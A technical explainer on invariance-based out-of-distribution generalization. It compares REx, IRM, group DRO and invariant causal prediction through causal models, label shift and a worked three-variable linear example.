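# The stability of causal prediction under interventions, and when REx and IRM find it

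## Environments, interventions and what REx and IRM ask of a predictor

Out-of-distribution generalization is the problem of predicting well on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. The usual example is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For cows in a pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a second seaside photograph, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Cows in training photographs probably stand mostly on grass, so relying on the grass doesn't reduce a classifier's accuracy until it is tested on cows elsewhere.

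The paper's main experiment used images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. A classifier trained on images from ten sites in the American Southwest mislabelled 19.06% of new images from those sites and 41.04% of images from nine other sites. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than double the first. The scenery therefore probably does not explain the whole gap, and lighting and camera type also differ between sites. *WildIng* (2026) pairs these images with photographs from the African savanna to study recognition across regions.

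Risk Extrapolation (REx) and Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) are training methods that require data from several sources. Both use the differences between the sources to find a predictor that should keep working on data from other sources. They differ in which quantity must be the same across the training sources.

### Environments and risk

An environment, which some papers call a domain, is one source of data with its own joint distribution of features X and target Y, such as a camera site or a country. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cow pictures from two countries, where 80% of the pictures from one and 90% from the other have green pasture behind the cow. Grass predicts cows well in both countries, but the strength of the link varies. This variation is evidence that the link is spurious, meaning we shouldn't expect it to hold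 in the same way in new places. Pooling and shuffling the pictures from the two countries destroys this evidence.

Only some ways of splitting data yield useful environments. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so we learn nothing from comparing them. Splitting on an arbitrary variable can even create spurious links. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) gives a safe rule, which is to split on a variable that is neither the target nor a direct or indirect effect of it.

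The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

Rₑ(f) = Eₑ[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here ℓ is the loss, for example the squared error (f(X) − Y)². The aim of out-of-distribution generalization is a low worst-case risk over a set F of environments:

R(f; F) = max Rₑ(f) over all e in F

F contains environments that the training data do not cover, and we make our assumptions when we choose F. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* that no predictor can do well in every conceivable environment. F therefore has to exclude some of them. Causal models offer one way to describe F.

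### Causal models and interventions

In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. This function is called the variable's mechanism. The noise terms are independent of one another, and no variable causes itself, even indirectly.

A causal feature is a cause of the target, and an anticausal feature is an effect of it. Prediction from effects is very common. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image and a classifier infers the digit from that image. Its example of prediction from causes is using the genomic sequence to predict how a cell splices a gene. The causal predictor uses only the target's direct causes and returns the target's mean given them.

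An intervention changes the mechanism or noise of one or more variables and leaves those of the other variables unchanged. The most drastic kind, written do(X = x), fixes a variable at a constant and cuts it off from its causes. A gentler kind, the noise intervention in Peters and colleagues, rescales or shifts a variable's noise. Both kinds usually also change the distributions of variables further down the causal chain, although the mechanisms of those variables stay the same. Each intervention produces a new environment, so a list of permitted interventions describes F.

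Interventions on the features come in two sorts, depending on which side of the target the feature lies.

- An intervention on a cause changes how often its different values occur. If nothing else moves, the result is covariate shift: the distribution of the features changes, and the distribution of the target given the features does not.
- An intervention on an effect is more troublesome for a predictor that uses it. The target's own mechanism is untouched, yet the distribution of the target given all the features changes, because the effect now carries different information about the target.

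The methods differ mainly in how they treat interventions on the target, and three kinds matter here. The first makes the target's noise grow or shrink but leaves the target's mean given its causes unchanged. The second changes that mean, for example by doubling a coefficient. The third sets the target to a fixed value, so its causes no longer affect it. Schölkopf and colleagues had already treated a change in noise and a change in the function as separate problems.

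Peters and colleagues exclude interventions on the target from their basic set-up, and Krueger and colleagues likewise take the target's mechanism as fixed in their causal theory. Arjovsky and colleagues let the target's noise variance vary within a finite range, provided that the target's mean given its direct causes is the same in every environment. They allow this because noise levels vary in real problems and do not affect the best prediction rule. None of the three allows interventions that double a coefficient in the target's equation or force the target to a fixed value.

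The word "heteroskedastic" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. In statistics it normally describes noise that varies with the input, so that the target is harder to predict at some feature values than at others in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues use it for noise that varies across environments, so that the target is harder to predict in some environments than in others at the same feature values. A dataset can have either kind of noise, both or neither.

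### The three-variable model

A small linear model is enough to exhibit most of these changes. It has one cause X1, the target Y and one effect X2:

X1 = N1, Y = X1 + NY, X2 = Y + N2

The three noises N1, NY and N2 are independent with mean zero and variances v1, vY and v2, any of which may differ between environments. The predictor is a·X1 + b·X2. Substituting the equations into it and subtracting Y gives the prediction error:

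(a + b − 1)·N1 + (b − 1)·NY + b·N2

Because the noises are independent, the risk under squared error is a sum of three terms:

R(a, b) = (a + b − 1)²·v1 + (1 − b)²·vY + b²·v2

Krueger and colleagues derive the same expression for arbitrary coefficients between the variables. The causal predictor has a = 1 and b = 0, and its risk is vY.

Within a single environment, the causal predictor is not the most accurate. The first term of the risk vanishes when a = 1 − b, and the other two are then smallest at b = vY/(vY + v2). Arjovsky and colleagues, whose model this is, set v2 to 1 and set both v1 and vY to 10 in one environment and 20 in another. (Their printed formula for b uses the standard deviation where it should use the variance.) The best b is then about 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. In the first environment, the predictor with the best b has a risk of 0.91, compared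 with 10 for the causal predictor. A method that arrives at the causal predictor therefore gives up much training accuracy.

The best coefficients depend on vY and v2 but not on v1. A change in v1 alone is covariate shift, even though X2 is among the features, whereas a change in vY or v2 alters the distribution of Y given X1 and X2.

### Objectives built from the risks

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the standard way to train a predictor. It minimises the average loss over the pooled data:

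minimise Σₑ nₑ·Rₑ(f) / Σₑ nₑ

where nₑ is the number of examples from environment e. ERM makes no comparison across environments; each one counts in proportion to its size.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimises the largest training risk:

minimise maxₑ Rₑ(f)

Distributionally robust optimization compares the environments only to find the one with the highest risk. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) starts from the worst case over all mixtures of the training groups. A mixture's risk is a weighted average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the highest of them, and the worst case is always a single group. The same formula applies to environments, but the paper's groups are narrower. Each combines a label with a known spurious attribute, such as waterbirds against a land background, so the user has to name the suspect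 feature in advance.

REx goes beyond mixtures. Its first version, MM-REx, also takes a worst case over weighted sums of the training risks, but the weights may be negative:

minimise max Σₑ λₑ·Rₑ(f), where the weights λₑ sum to 1 and none is below λmin

For m environments the inner maximum has a closed form:

(1 − m·λmin)·maxₑ Rₑ(f) + λmin·Σₑ Rₑ(f)

Setting λmin = 0 gives group DRO. With a negative λmin, every environment except the worst receives a negative weight, so reducing the risk in those environments increases the objective. This is meant to account for the possibility that if the risk rises from one training environment to the next, it may rise further in the same direction at test time. The extrapolated environments may not be valid probability distributions, because negative weights can assign negative probability to some examples. As λmin approaches −∞, the objective stays finite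 only for predictors with equal risks across the training environments.

V-REx, the second version, penalises the variance of the risks:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β·Var(R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f))

The penalty is proportional to the average squared difference between pairs of training risks. With β = 0 and environments of equal size, V-REx is ERM. Making β very large forces the risks to be equal. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective in practice. In their theorems, a predictor "satisfies REx" if it has the lowest risk among the predictors whose risks are exactly equal across environments.

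These objectives can select very different predictors. Suppose predictor A has risks 1 and 3 in two equally large environments, and predictor B has risk 3.2 in both. ERM selects A, and so does group DRO, since A's worst risk is 3. Under MM-REx with λmin = −1, A scores 2·3 − 1 = 5 and B scores 3.2, so MM-REx selects B. V-REx also selects B once β exceeds 2.4. Since B has higher risk than A in both training environments, choosing it makes sense only if the gap between A's risks is a sign that A may do worse in future environments.

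All of these formulas use expected losses, and a large neural network can make them uninformative on its training data by memorising it. When every training risk is near zero, the largest risk nearly equals the average and the variance between the risks is also near zero. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Under standard settings, ERM and group DRO both fitted the training set almost perfectly in every group, and both scored 41.1% on the worst group at test time. With a much stronger penalty on the size of the weights, group DRO rose to 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%. Krueger and colleagues saw the same problem on an image task, where long training with plain ERM shrank both the REx penalty and the penalty in IRM's practical version.

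### IRM and its practical form

IRM splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the features into some summary of them, and a classifier w, which turns the summary into a prediction. (The word classifier applies to regression too.) The objective has two levels:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w being a minimiser of Rₑ(w′∘Φ) over all classifiers w′, for every training environment e

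IRM's constraint requires that, for a fixed representation Φ, a single classifier w be optimal in every environment. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the optimal classifier returns the mean of Y given Φ(X). This mean must therefore be the same function of Φ(X) in every environment, at least for the values of Φ(X) that the environments share.

The problem is hard to solve as it stands, because checking the constraint for a single Φ already takes one optimisation per environment. IRMv1 replaces the constraint with a penalty. The obvious penalty is the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment, but Arjovsky and colleagues show on the three-variable model that this distance jumps at exactly the representation that ignores X2. They measure instead how steeply the risk changes as w moves. A second difficulty is that Φ can shrink while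 w grows to compensate, which lowers the penalty and leaves the predictions as they were. Fixing w at the number 1 removes that freedom, and Φ becomes the whole predictor:

minimise Σₑ { Rₑ(Φ) + λ·[d/dw Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1]² }

IRMv1 compares the slopes of the risks with zero: in each environment, no small rescaling of the prediction should lower the risk. For squared error the slope is 2·Eₑ[Φ(X)·(Φ(X) − Y)], so the penalty vanishes when the expected product of prediction and error is zero in every environment. For the predictor a·X1 + b·X2 in the three-variable model, half the slope is

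(a + b)(a + b − 1)·v1 + b(b − 1)·vY + b²·v2

This condition is weaker than the original constraint because it compares a predictor only with rescaled copies of itself. For instance, a predictor that always returns zero meets this condition in every environment, and only the risk term in the objective penalizes that predictor.

### ICP, and the quantity each method matches

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the method of Peters and colleagues, is older than both and has a different output. It returns a set of variables that are probably causes of the target. For each subset S of the features, ICP tests the hypothesis that one linear model

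Y = γ·X_S + ε

holds in all environments, with the same coefficients γ, an error ε independent of the features X_S, and the same distribution of ε everywhere. The output is the intersection of all the subsets that survive. If every test has a false-rejection rate of at most α, and the true causes satisfy the hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − α the output contains no false cause. It may well miss true ones, and with a single environment it is normally empty. The cost of searching through subsets grows very quickly with the number of features, and the features must be quantities that could plausibly be causes, which individual pixels are not. The tests in actual use are cruder than the hypothesis: one version compares regression coefficients and error variances, and a faster one compares the means and variances of the errors.

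ICP requires a predictor's errors to have the same distribution in every environment, REx requires the same average loss, and IRM requires the target to have the same mean given the representation. ICP's condition implies the other two, because errors that have one distribution and are independent of the features used give one average loss and one conditional mean. The REx and IRM conditions do not imply each other. If the target's noise has variance 1 in one environment and 2 in another, the target's mean can be the same function of the features in both while the squared-error risks differ. A predictor that is always 1 too high in one environment and always 1 too low in another has a squared-error risk of 1 in both, but the target's mean given the features differs by 2 between them.

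In the three-variable model, the predictor f(X) = X1 has error NY, up to sign. Across environments, ICP compares the distribution of NY for this predictor, REx compares the variance vY, and IRM compares the mean of Y given X1.

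## Why prediction from causes is more stable than prediction from effects

In a structural causal model with independent noises, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable. Each factor is the distribution of that variable given its direct causes. In the three-variable model:

P(X1, Y, X2) = P(X1) · P(Y | X1) · P(X2 | Y)

Each factor describes one mechanism together with its noise. An intervention on a variable replaces that variable's factor and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if someone recalibrates the instrument that records X2, only P(X2 | Y) changes. The causal predictor comes from P(Y | X1), which only an intervention on Y can change.

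The distribution of Y given its effect X2 is not one of the factors. We have to work it out with Bayes' rule:

P(Y | X2) = P(X2 | Y) · P(Y) / P(X2), where P(Y) = ∫ P(Y | X1) · P(X1) dX1

All three factors enter this expression, so an intervention on any of the three variables can change the best way to predict Y from X2.

### Independent mechanisms

We can also write the joint distribution in the reverse order, as P(X2) · P(Y | X2) · P(X1 | Y). Both products are correct within any single environment, but they differ in how many factors change between environments. Suppose all three noise variances are 1 and v1 then rises to 4. In the causal order, only P(X1) changes. In the reverse order, all three factors change: the variance of X2 goes from 3 to 6, the slope of Y on X2 from 2/3 to 5/6, and the slope of X1 on Y from 1/2 to 4/5. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*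 (2023) describes the same asymmetry for two variables, where intervening on the cause changes one term of the causal product and often both terms of the reversed one.

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, give an example with weather stations. Altitude affects temperature. Austria and Switzerland have stations at different altitudes, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature may differ a lot between the two countries. The distribution of temperature given altitude should still be nearly the same in both, because it reflects the physics of the atmosphere. The distribution of altitude given temperature also depends on where each country put its stations, so it should differ.

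The general assumption behind this example is the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, changing one mechanism of a system does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The independence is between mechanisms and not variables, so X1 and Y can still be strongly correlated. The principle is also a stronger claim than the factorisation, because independent noises guarantee that the product exists but not that real environments differ in only one or two of its factors. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues state that further claim as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, under which small changes in a distribution usually affect only some of the causal factors.

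The idea is much older than machine learning. The economist Trygve Haavelmo assumed in the 1940s that changing one equation of a structural model leaves the others intact. He called this property autonomy, and researchers who work on causal graphs call it modularity. Herbert Simon reportedly used it to decide the direction of causation, taking the true causal order to be the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention.

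When X1 causes Y, an environment can change P(Y) without changing P(X1 | Y) only by coincidence. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) discusses a set-up in which a child's behaviour determines the cause, and the effect is a speed recorded by a measuring unit with a light barrier. Replacing the child changes the distribution of the cause, and moving the light barrier changes the mechanism. We would have to do both, and match the two changes exactly, to change the distribution of the recorded speed while preserving the distribution of the cause given that speed.

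### Slopes and errors in the three-variable model

The slope of the best linear prediction of Y from one feature is their covariance divided by the variance of the feature. For X1, both quantities equal v1, so the slope is always 1. For X2, the covariance is the variance of Y, which is v1 + vY, and the slope is

(v1 + vY) / (v1 + vY + v2)

The expected squared error is vY for prediction from X1 and (v1 + vY)·v2 / (v1 + vY + v2) for prediction from X2. The last column of the table gives the error of a predictor that learned the slope 2/3 in the first environment and still uses it in the others.

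| Noise variances | Slope on X1 | Error from X1 | Best slope on X2 | Error from X2, best slope | Error from X2, slope 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| v1 = 4 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| vY = 4 | 1 | 4 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| v2 = 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 2 |

The slope on X2 changes because X2 is a noisy copy of Y. When Y varies more, more of the variation in X2 comes from Y, and the best prediction follows X2 more closely. When v2 rises, more of the variation in X2 is noise, and the best prediction stays closer to the mean. The slope stays the same only if v1 + vY and v2 change in the same proportion, which is unlikely when the mechanisms are independent.

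In the first environment, the effect is the better feature, with an error of 2/3 compared with 1 for the cause, X1. The cause predicts better when v2 increases a lot. At v2 = 100, predicting from the effect with the same slope of 2/3 gives an error of about 45, while predicting from X1 still gives an error of 1.

In the third row of the table, vY rises to 4. The causal rule is unchanged and is still the best possible rule based on X1, but its error quadruples, while the outdated rule based on X2 has an error of only 1. Stability in this argument therefore means that we need not refit the rule. Its error can still change, and another rule can be more accurate. This distinction separates REx, which compares errors, from IRM, which compares rules.

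A predictor that uses both features falls in between in stability. With all variances at 1, the best one is X1/2 + X2/2, with an error of 1/2. Raising v1 alone is only covariate shift and changes neither this predictor nor its error. If the coefficients are fixed, raising v2 to 4 increases the error to 5/4, and raising it to 100 increases the error to about 25.

The risk formula for a·X1 + b·X2 contains the terms b²·v2 and (a + b − 1)²·v1. If v2 can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case risk is finite only when b = 0, and if v1 can also be arbitrarily large, a must be 1. The causal predictor is then the only linear predictor with a finite worst-case risk, provided vY is bounded. If the changes are small, the causal predictor is no longer the safest choice. With vY fixed at 1 and v2 never above 4, the predictor with a = 4/5 and b = 1/5 has a worst-case risk of 0.8, below the causal predictor's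 risk of 1.

### When the causal rule changes too

The argument does not hold if the target's mean given its causes changes. Suppose the coefficient of X1 in Y's equation doubles and all noise variances stay at 1. The old causal rule still predicts X1, although the mean is now 2·X1, so its error rises from 1 to 2. The old rule based on X2 has an error of only 1.

Intervening on the target favours prediction from the effect even more clearly. If an experimenter sets Y at random with its original variance of 2, X1 no longer helps predict Y, and the old causal rule has an error of 3. Prediction from X2 keeps the same slope and its error of 2/3, because the intervention does not change the mechanism from Y to X2.

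The causal rule also requires all the relevant direct causes. Peters and colleagues point out that indirect causes, or an incomplete set of direct ones, may not give a stable prediction. Suppose a variable X0 causes X1 with coefficient c, and X1 causes Y as before. The slope of Y on X0 is c, which changes when someone alters how X1 depends on X0, even though X0 is a cause of Y.

A hidden common cause does similar damage. Let H be an unobserved variable that affects both X1 and Y:

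X1 = H + N1, Y = X1 + H + NY

With all variances at 1, the slope of Y on X1 is 1.5, because H tends to be high when X1 is high, and H also raises Y. When v1 rises to 4, X1 carries less information about H and the slope falls to 1.2. If an experimenter sets X1 at random, the slope is 1. Intervening only on the cause, X1, therefore changes the best rule for predicting Y from X1.

*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) illustrates confounding with two genes whose activity has the same strong correlation with a trait in passively collected data. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a common cause with it, so switching off gene A reduces the trait but switching off gene B does not affect it. The paper's models normally assume that there are no such hidden common causes (causal sufficiency).

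For linear models, Peters and colleagues need only the weaker condition that the target's noise is independent of the noises of its direct and indirect causes. A hidden variable that affects Y and X2 but not X1 therefore acts as additional noise in Y and leaves the slope on X1 at 1. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust, 2026) attributes part of the weak benchmark record of methods for new environments to a mismatch between their structural assumptions and what real problems require.

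The fitted rule may not be stable even when the true conditional distribution is. Schölkopf and colleagues warned in 2012 that learning from finite data may favour simple functions that fit well where the training inputs are common and badly elsewhere. For example, suppose the true relation is Y = X1² plus noise and we fit a straight line. The best line has slope 2 if X1 is distributed symmetrically around 1, and slope 6 if it is distributed symmetrically around 3. The mechanism is the same in both environments, but the line changes because it only approximates the curve locally.

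### Causal and anticausal learning

Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) distinguished causal prediction, which predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal prediction, which predicts a cause from its effect. Their model has one cause, one effect and no hidden common cause. They assumed that the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that turns it into the effect contain no information about each other. Under this assumption, a change in the distribution of the inputs in causal prediction gives no reason to expect a change in the distribution of the target given the inputs. In anticausal prediction, the distribution of the target given the inputs depends on how common each value of the target is.

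The two directions of prediction can also differ in complexity. In one of the paper's examples, the effect X equals Y plus noise, with both Y and the noise uniformly distributed. The mean of X given Y is a straight line, but the mean of Y given X generally isn't. If Y ranges from 0 to 1 and the noise from −1/4 to 1/4, the mean of Y given X has slope 1 in the middle and slope 1/2 near both ends, where the limits on Y rule out some values. A different distribution of Y would give a different curve.

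The paper tested one consequence of the assumption with published results on semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to a labelled training set. Unlabelled inputs provide information about P(X). In causal prediction, P(X) should contain no information about P(Y | X), so the extra inputs should not help. In anticausal prediction they may help, for instance if each class forms its own cluster of inputs.

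The results mostly agreed with this prediction. In regression, the extra inputs reduced the error on all seven datasets the researchers classed as anticausal (p = 0.0156, the smallest value a two-sided signed-rank test can give with seven datasets), but did not significantly reduce it on the nine causal datasets (p = 0.65). In classification, one comparison had one causal dataset out of eight, and another had three out of 26. The extra inputs did not significantly improve results on any of these four, but they did on several anticausal or confounded datasets. There were few causal datasets, and the sorting was subjective. The analysis also involved no interventions and tested only whether one mechanism carries information about another, so it is at most indirect evidence for stability.

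In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) classify reading handwritten digits, recognising objects from images or sound, and inferring people's sentiments from their behaviour as anticausal tasks. They argue that a model may work on unfamiliar inputs if it has identified a causal mechanism, because that mechanism applies to any input. A model that predicts causes directly from effects has to learn the inverse of a mechanism, and inverses can be badly behaved. For example, factoring the product of two primes is much harder than multiplying them, and the inverse of x + sin(x) can't be written in elementary functions.

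These examples show that inversion can be hard, but they don't show that it is hard for images or text. The paper acknowledges that anticausal learning often works well on familiar data, partly because we usually want only a coarse property of the cause, such as which digit someone meant to write. As a remedy, it proposes searching through possible causes with a model of the mechanism. To classify a photograph of a cat, a program would render objects from a library at all angles until one matched the photograph. When the mechanism is known and deterministic and the list of causes is finite, this search always finds a valid cause if there is one. Learning the mechanism and making the search fast are the difficult parts.

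### Label shift

If all the features are effects of the target, the causal predictor has no causes to use, so it ignores the features and returns the target's overall mean. In such a task, the distribution of the features given the target is stable. Label shift, also known as prior probability shift, is a change in the frequencies of the target's values that leaves this distribution unchanged.

A medical test shows how label shift affects prediction. Suppose the test is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, in every population. If 10% of a population has the disease, half of those who test positive are ill. If 50% has it, 90% of those who test positive are ill. The correct prediction from a positive result therefore differs between the populations, even though the test works the same way in both. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes this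 as a structural difficulty for IRM in anticausal tasks, since IRM looks for a rule from features to target that is the same everywhere.

If we know the new class shares, the correction is simple:

P′(Y | X) is proportional to P(Y | X) · P′(Y) / P(Y)

where the primes mark the new environment. If we don't know them, we can often estimate them from unlabelled data. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) explains the standard approach, which uses the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it assigns each label to members of each true class. In the medical example, if a share q of the new population is ill, the share of positive tests is 0.9·q + 0.1·(1 − q). If 42% of the tests are positive, then q is 0.4. The calculation needs an invertible matrix, so it fails for a test that is positive equally often for the healthy and the ill.

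The main alternative, expectation-maximization, switches between estimating the class shares and updating the predictions. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), expectation-maximization was clearly more accurate than the confusion-matrix approach in earlier comparisons when the classifier's probabilities were well calibrated. Both approaches need data from the new environment, which REx and IRM do not use.

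The label shift assumption can also be too strict. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) considers a disease whose frequency changes by different amounts in different age groups, while the distribution of symptoms given illness and age stays the same. The distribution of symptoms among all ill people can then change, because the mix of ages among them has changed.

### Methods for anticausal tasks

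Methods for anticausal tasks usually look for the part of the features that has a stable distribution given the target. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) starts from a variable Z that should not affect the prediction. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to Z if changing Z, with everything else held fixed, would not change its output for any item. For example, a program that infers a film's star rating from the text of a review should not respond to the genre, so replacing a comedy actor's name with a romance actor's should not change the prediction.

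We can't check this condition directly because we never observe the same review with a different genre. We can check some of its consequences, which depend on the causal direction. The prediction must be independent of Z given Y in the anticausal case, and independent of Z without conditioning on Y in the causal case, where Y and Z share a hidden common cause. The paper's causal example is predicting how many readers will mark a product review as helpful, with the review's sentiment as Z.

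The choice of condition affects accuracy. Suppose 80% of romantic comedies and 40% of horror films in a dataset have high ratings. A perfect predictor returns "high" for 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, so its output depends on genre. It satisfies the anticausal condition because its output doesn't depend on genre once we know the rating. Penalizing violations of the causal condition would force this predictor to make mistakes.

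Veitch and colleagues prove a guarantee for environments that share the same causal structure and P(Y) and differ only in a hidden common cause or in how items entered the sample. In the anticausal case, the invariant predictor with the lowest risk in the training environment also has the lowest risk of any invariant predictor in the other environments. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) restates the reason, which is that once the prediction is independent of Z given Y, the risk depends only on P(Y) and the distribution of predictions given Y.

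The guarantee assumes that P(Y) is fixed, which excludes label shift, so it does not cover the medical example. The invariant predictor also may not have the best worst-case performance, because it ignores any part of the text that both Y and Z influence, even if that part is useful in every environment.

The penalties of Veitch and colleagues require a record of Z, or of a stand-in for it. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, drop this requirement and use several training environments. Their method, ACTIR, assumes that environments differ only in the distribution of a hidden common cause of Y and Z. It learns two outputs, g(X) and h(X), and combines them in each environment e:

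fₑ(X) = g(X) + Mₑ·h(X)

The first term is the same in every environment and should contain only stable information. The second contains the unstable features, and the matrix Mₑ adjusts their weight for each environment. If g(X) and h(X) separate the two kinds of information correctly, they are independent given Y under the assumed causal structure, and a penalty encourages this independence during training. A gradient penalty adapted from IRMv1 replaces the inner optimisation.

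The simulation in the ACTIR paper has a stable feature that agrees with a binary target 75% of the time. An unstable feature agrees with it 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% in the test environment. ERM's test accuracy was about 10%, and IRM and ACTIR both scored about 75%. After fine-tuning on ten labelled examples from the test environment, ACTIR rose to 89% and IRM stayed at 74%. ACTIR improved because it had kept the unstable feature in h(X), and that feature predicts well in the test environment once its sign is reversed. The method has no formal guarantee, because independence given Y is necessary but not sufficient for a correct separation. The paper also includes a counterexample in which ACTIR fails when its causal assumptions do not hold.

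More predictors are stable when fewer kinds of intervention are allowed, so ACTIR's stable predictor can use effects of the target without contradicting the argument for causes. Peters and colleagues allow arbitrary interventions on every variable except Y, and these can change how any effect of Y depends on Y. Jiang and Veitch allow only the hidden common cause to change, so the mechanisms that produce the features from Y and Z stay fixed.

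*Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) considers tasks in which the target Y and the environment both affect the features, such as classifying chest X-rays from hospitals with different protocols. The proposed method, ACIA, first learns a representation that keeps both influences. From this it learns a second representation that should be independent of the environment given Y, by penalising differences in its class means between environments. The paper describes interventions as changes to probability kernels, which are functions that assign a distribution to each state. This allows it to treat in the same way interventions that fix a variable and those that only alter its distribution, and the user does not have to supply a causal graph. Even if the second representation is independent of the environment given Y, the class shares can still change,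 and a classifier built on it may then need correcting.

Both papers report results on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images where the task is to detect tumours at a hospital outside the training set. Jiang and Veitch report 77.7% for ACTIR, 71.6% for IRM and 70.8% for ERM, averaged over five runs with standard errors of about two to three points. Behnam and Wang report 84.4% for ACIA and 65.5% for the best competing method they tested. That method scored lower than ERM did in the earlier paper, so the two experiments probably differ in set-up, and we can't tell from their figures how much better ACIA is than ACTIR.

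## Which changes each method survives in a three-variable linear model

In the three-variable model, the conditions that REx and IRM impose are polynomials in a and b, so we can solve for the predictor that each method returns after a given change. That predictor depends on which of the three noise variances differs between the training environments.

### The risk and the IRMv1 condition

The risk of the predictor a·X1 + b·X2 is

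R(a, b) = (a + b − 1)²·v1 + (b − 1)²·vY + b²·v2

The appendix of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* derives it for a slightly more general model, in which X1 enters Y with a coefficient w1 and Y enters X2 with a coefficient w2:

(a + w1·(b·w2 − 1))²·v1 + (b·w2 − 1)²·vY + b²·v2

The IRMv1 penalty vanishes when the expected product of the prediction and its error is zero in every environment. With both coefficients equal to 1, the prediction is (a + b)·N1 + b·NY + b·N2. The noises are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms drop out of the product and the condition is

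(a + b)(a + b − 1)·v1 + b(b − 1)·vY + b²·v2 = 0

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear predictors. A linear predictor can be split into a linear representation and a linear classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if the predictor's coefficients are orthogonal to the gradient of the risk in each environment. In this model, the condition is a·∂R/∂a + b·∂R/∂b = 0, which is the same equation multiplied by 2.

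If the noises are normally distributed, the mean of Y given the prediction is a multiple of the prediction, and the IRMv1 condition makes that multiple equal to 1 in every environment. A predictor that meets this condition therefore also satisfies IRM's original constraint. This equivalence requires all variables to have mean zero.

For a fixed predictor, both expressions are weighted sums of the three variances. If only one variance differs between environments, the predictor passes only if that variance's weight is zero. The weights are as follows.

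| Variance | Weight in the risk | Weight in the IRMv1 condition |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | (a + b − 1)² | (a + b)(a + b − 1) |
| vY | (b − 1)² | b(b − 1) |
| v2 | b² | b² |

For the causal predictor, vY has weight 1 in the risk and 0 in the IRMv1 condition, so REx rejects this predictor when the target's noise changes, but IRM does not.

In the calculations that follow, REx returns the lowest-risk predictor among those with exactly equal risks across environments. IRM returns the predictor with the lowest total training risk among those that meet the IRMv1 condition in every environment. These definitions describe the limit of each method as its penalty becomes very strong. The environments have equal size and unlimited data.

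### A change in the cause's noise

Suppose v1 differs between environments and vY = v2 = 1. REx then requires a + b = 1. The causal predictor is one of many that satisfy this. Their risk is (1 − b)² + b², which is lowest at b = 1/2, so REx returns a = b = 1/2, with a risk of 1/2.

IRM requires a + b to be 0 or 1 and the other two terms to cancel, which makes b either 0 or 1/2. Four predictors meet these conditions: the zero predictor, the causal predictor, (−1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2). The last is the best linear predictor in every environment, so IRM and ERM both return it too.

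All three methods therefore keep X2 and remain vulnerable to a later rise in v2. The causal predictor passed both tests and was rejected only because its training risk was higher. Krueger and colleagues explain that IRM can't help here because, under covariate shift alone, the full set of features already has a stable relation to the target, so looking only for stable relations gives no reason to discard any of them. They expect REx to help under covariate shift when a model has too little capacity to fit the whole input space, but a linear predictor has enough capacity in this model.

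ICP finds the cause, X1. It rejects the empty set because the variance of Y changes, and {X2} because the slope of Y on X2 changes. It accepts {X1} and {X1, X2}, whose intersection is {X1}. ICP succeeds here because it intersects the accepted sets, whereas REx and IRM choose the most accurate of the predictors that pass. More generally, Peters and colleagues prove that in linear models with normally distributed noise, one intervention on a parent of Y typically identifies all of Y's parents, provided that this parent doesn't cause any other parent and that every other parent causes it directly.

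### A change in the effect's noise

When only v2 changes, both methods require b = 0. REx then minimises (a − 1)²·v1 + vY, which gives a = 1. IRM also requires a(a − 1)·v1 = 0, so a is 0 or 1, and it chooses a = 1 because that has the lower risk. Both methods therefore return the causal predictor. Krueger and colleagues derive the REx result for arbitrary coefficients in their appendix, where a = w1.

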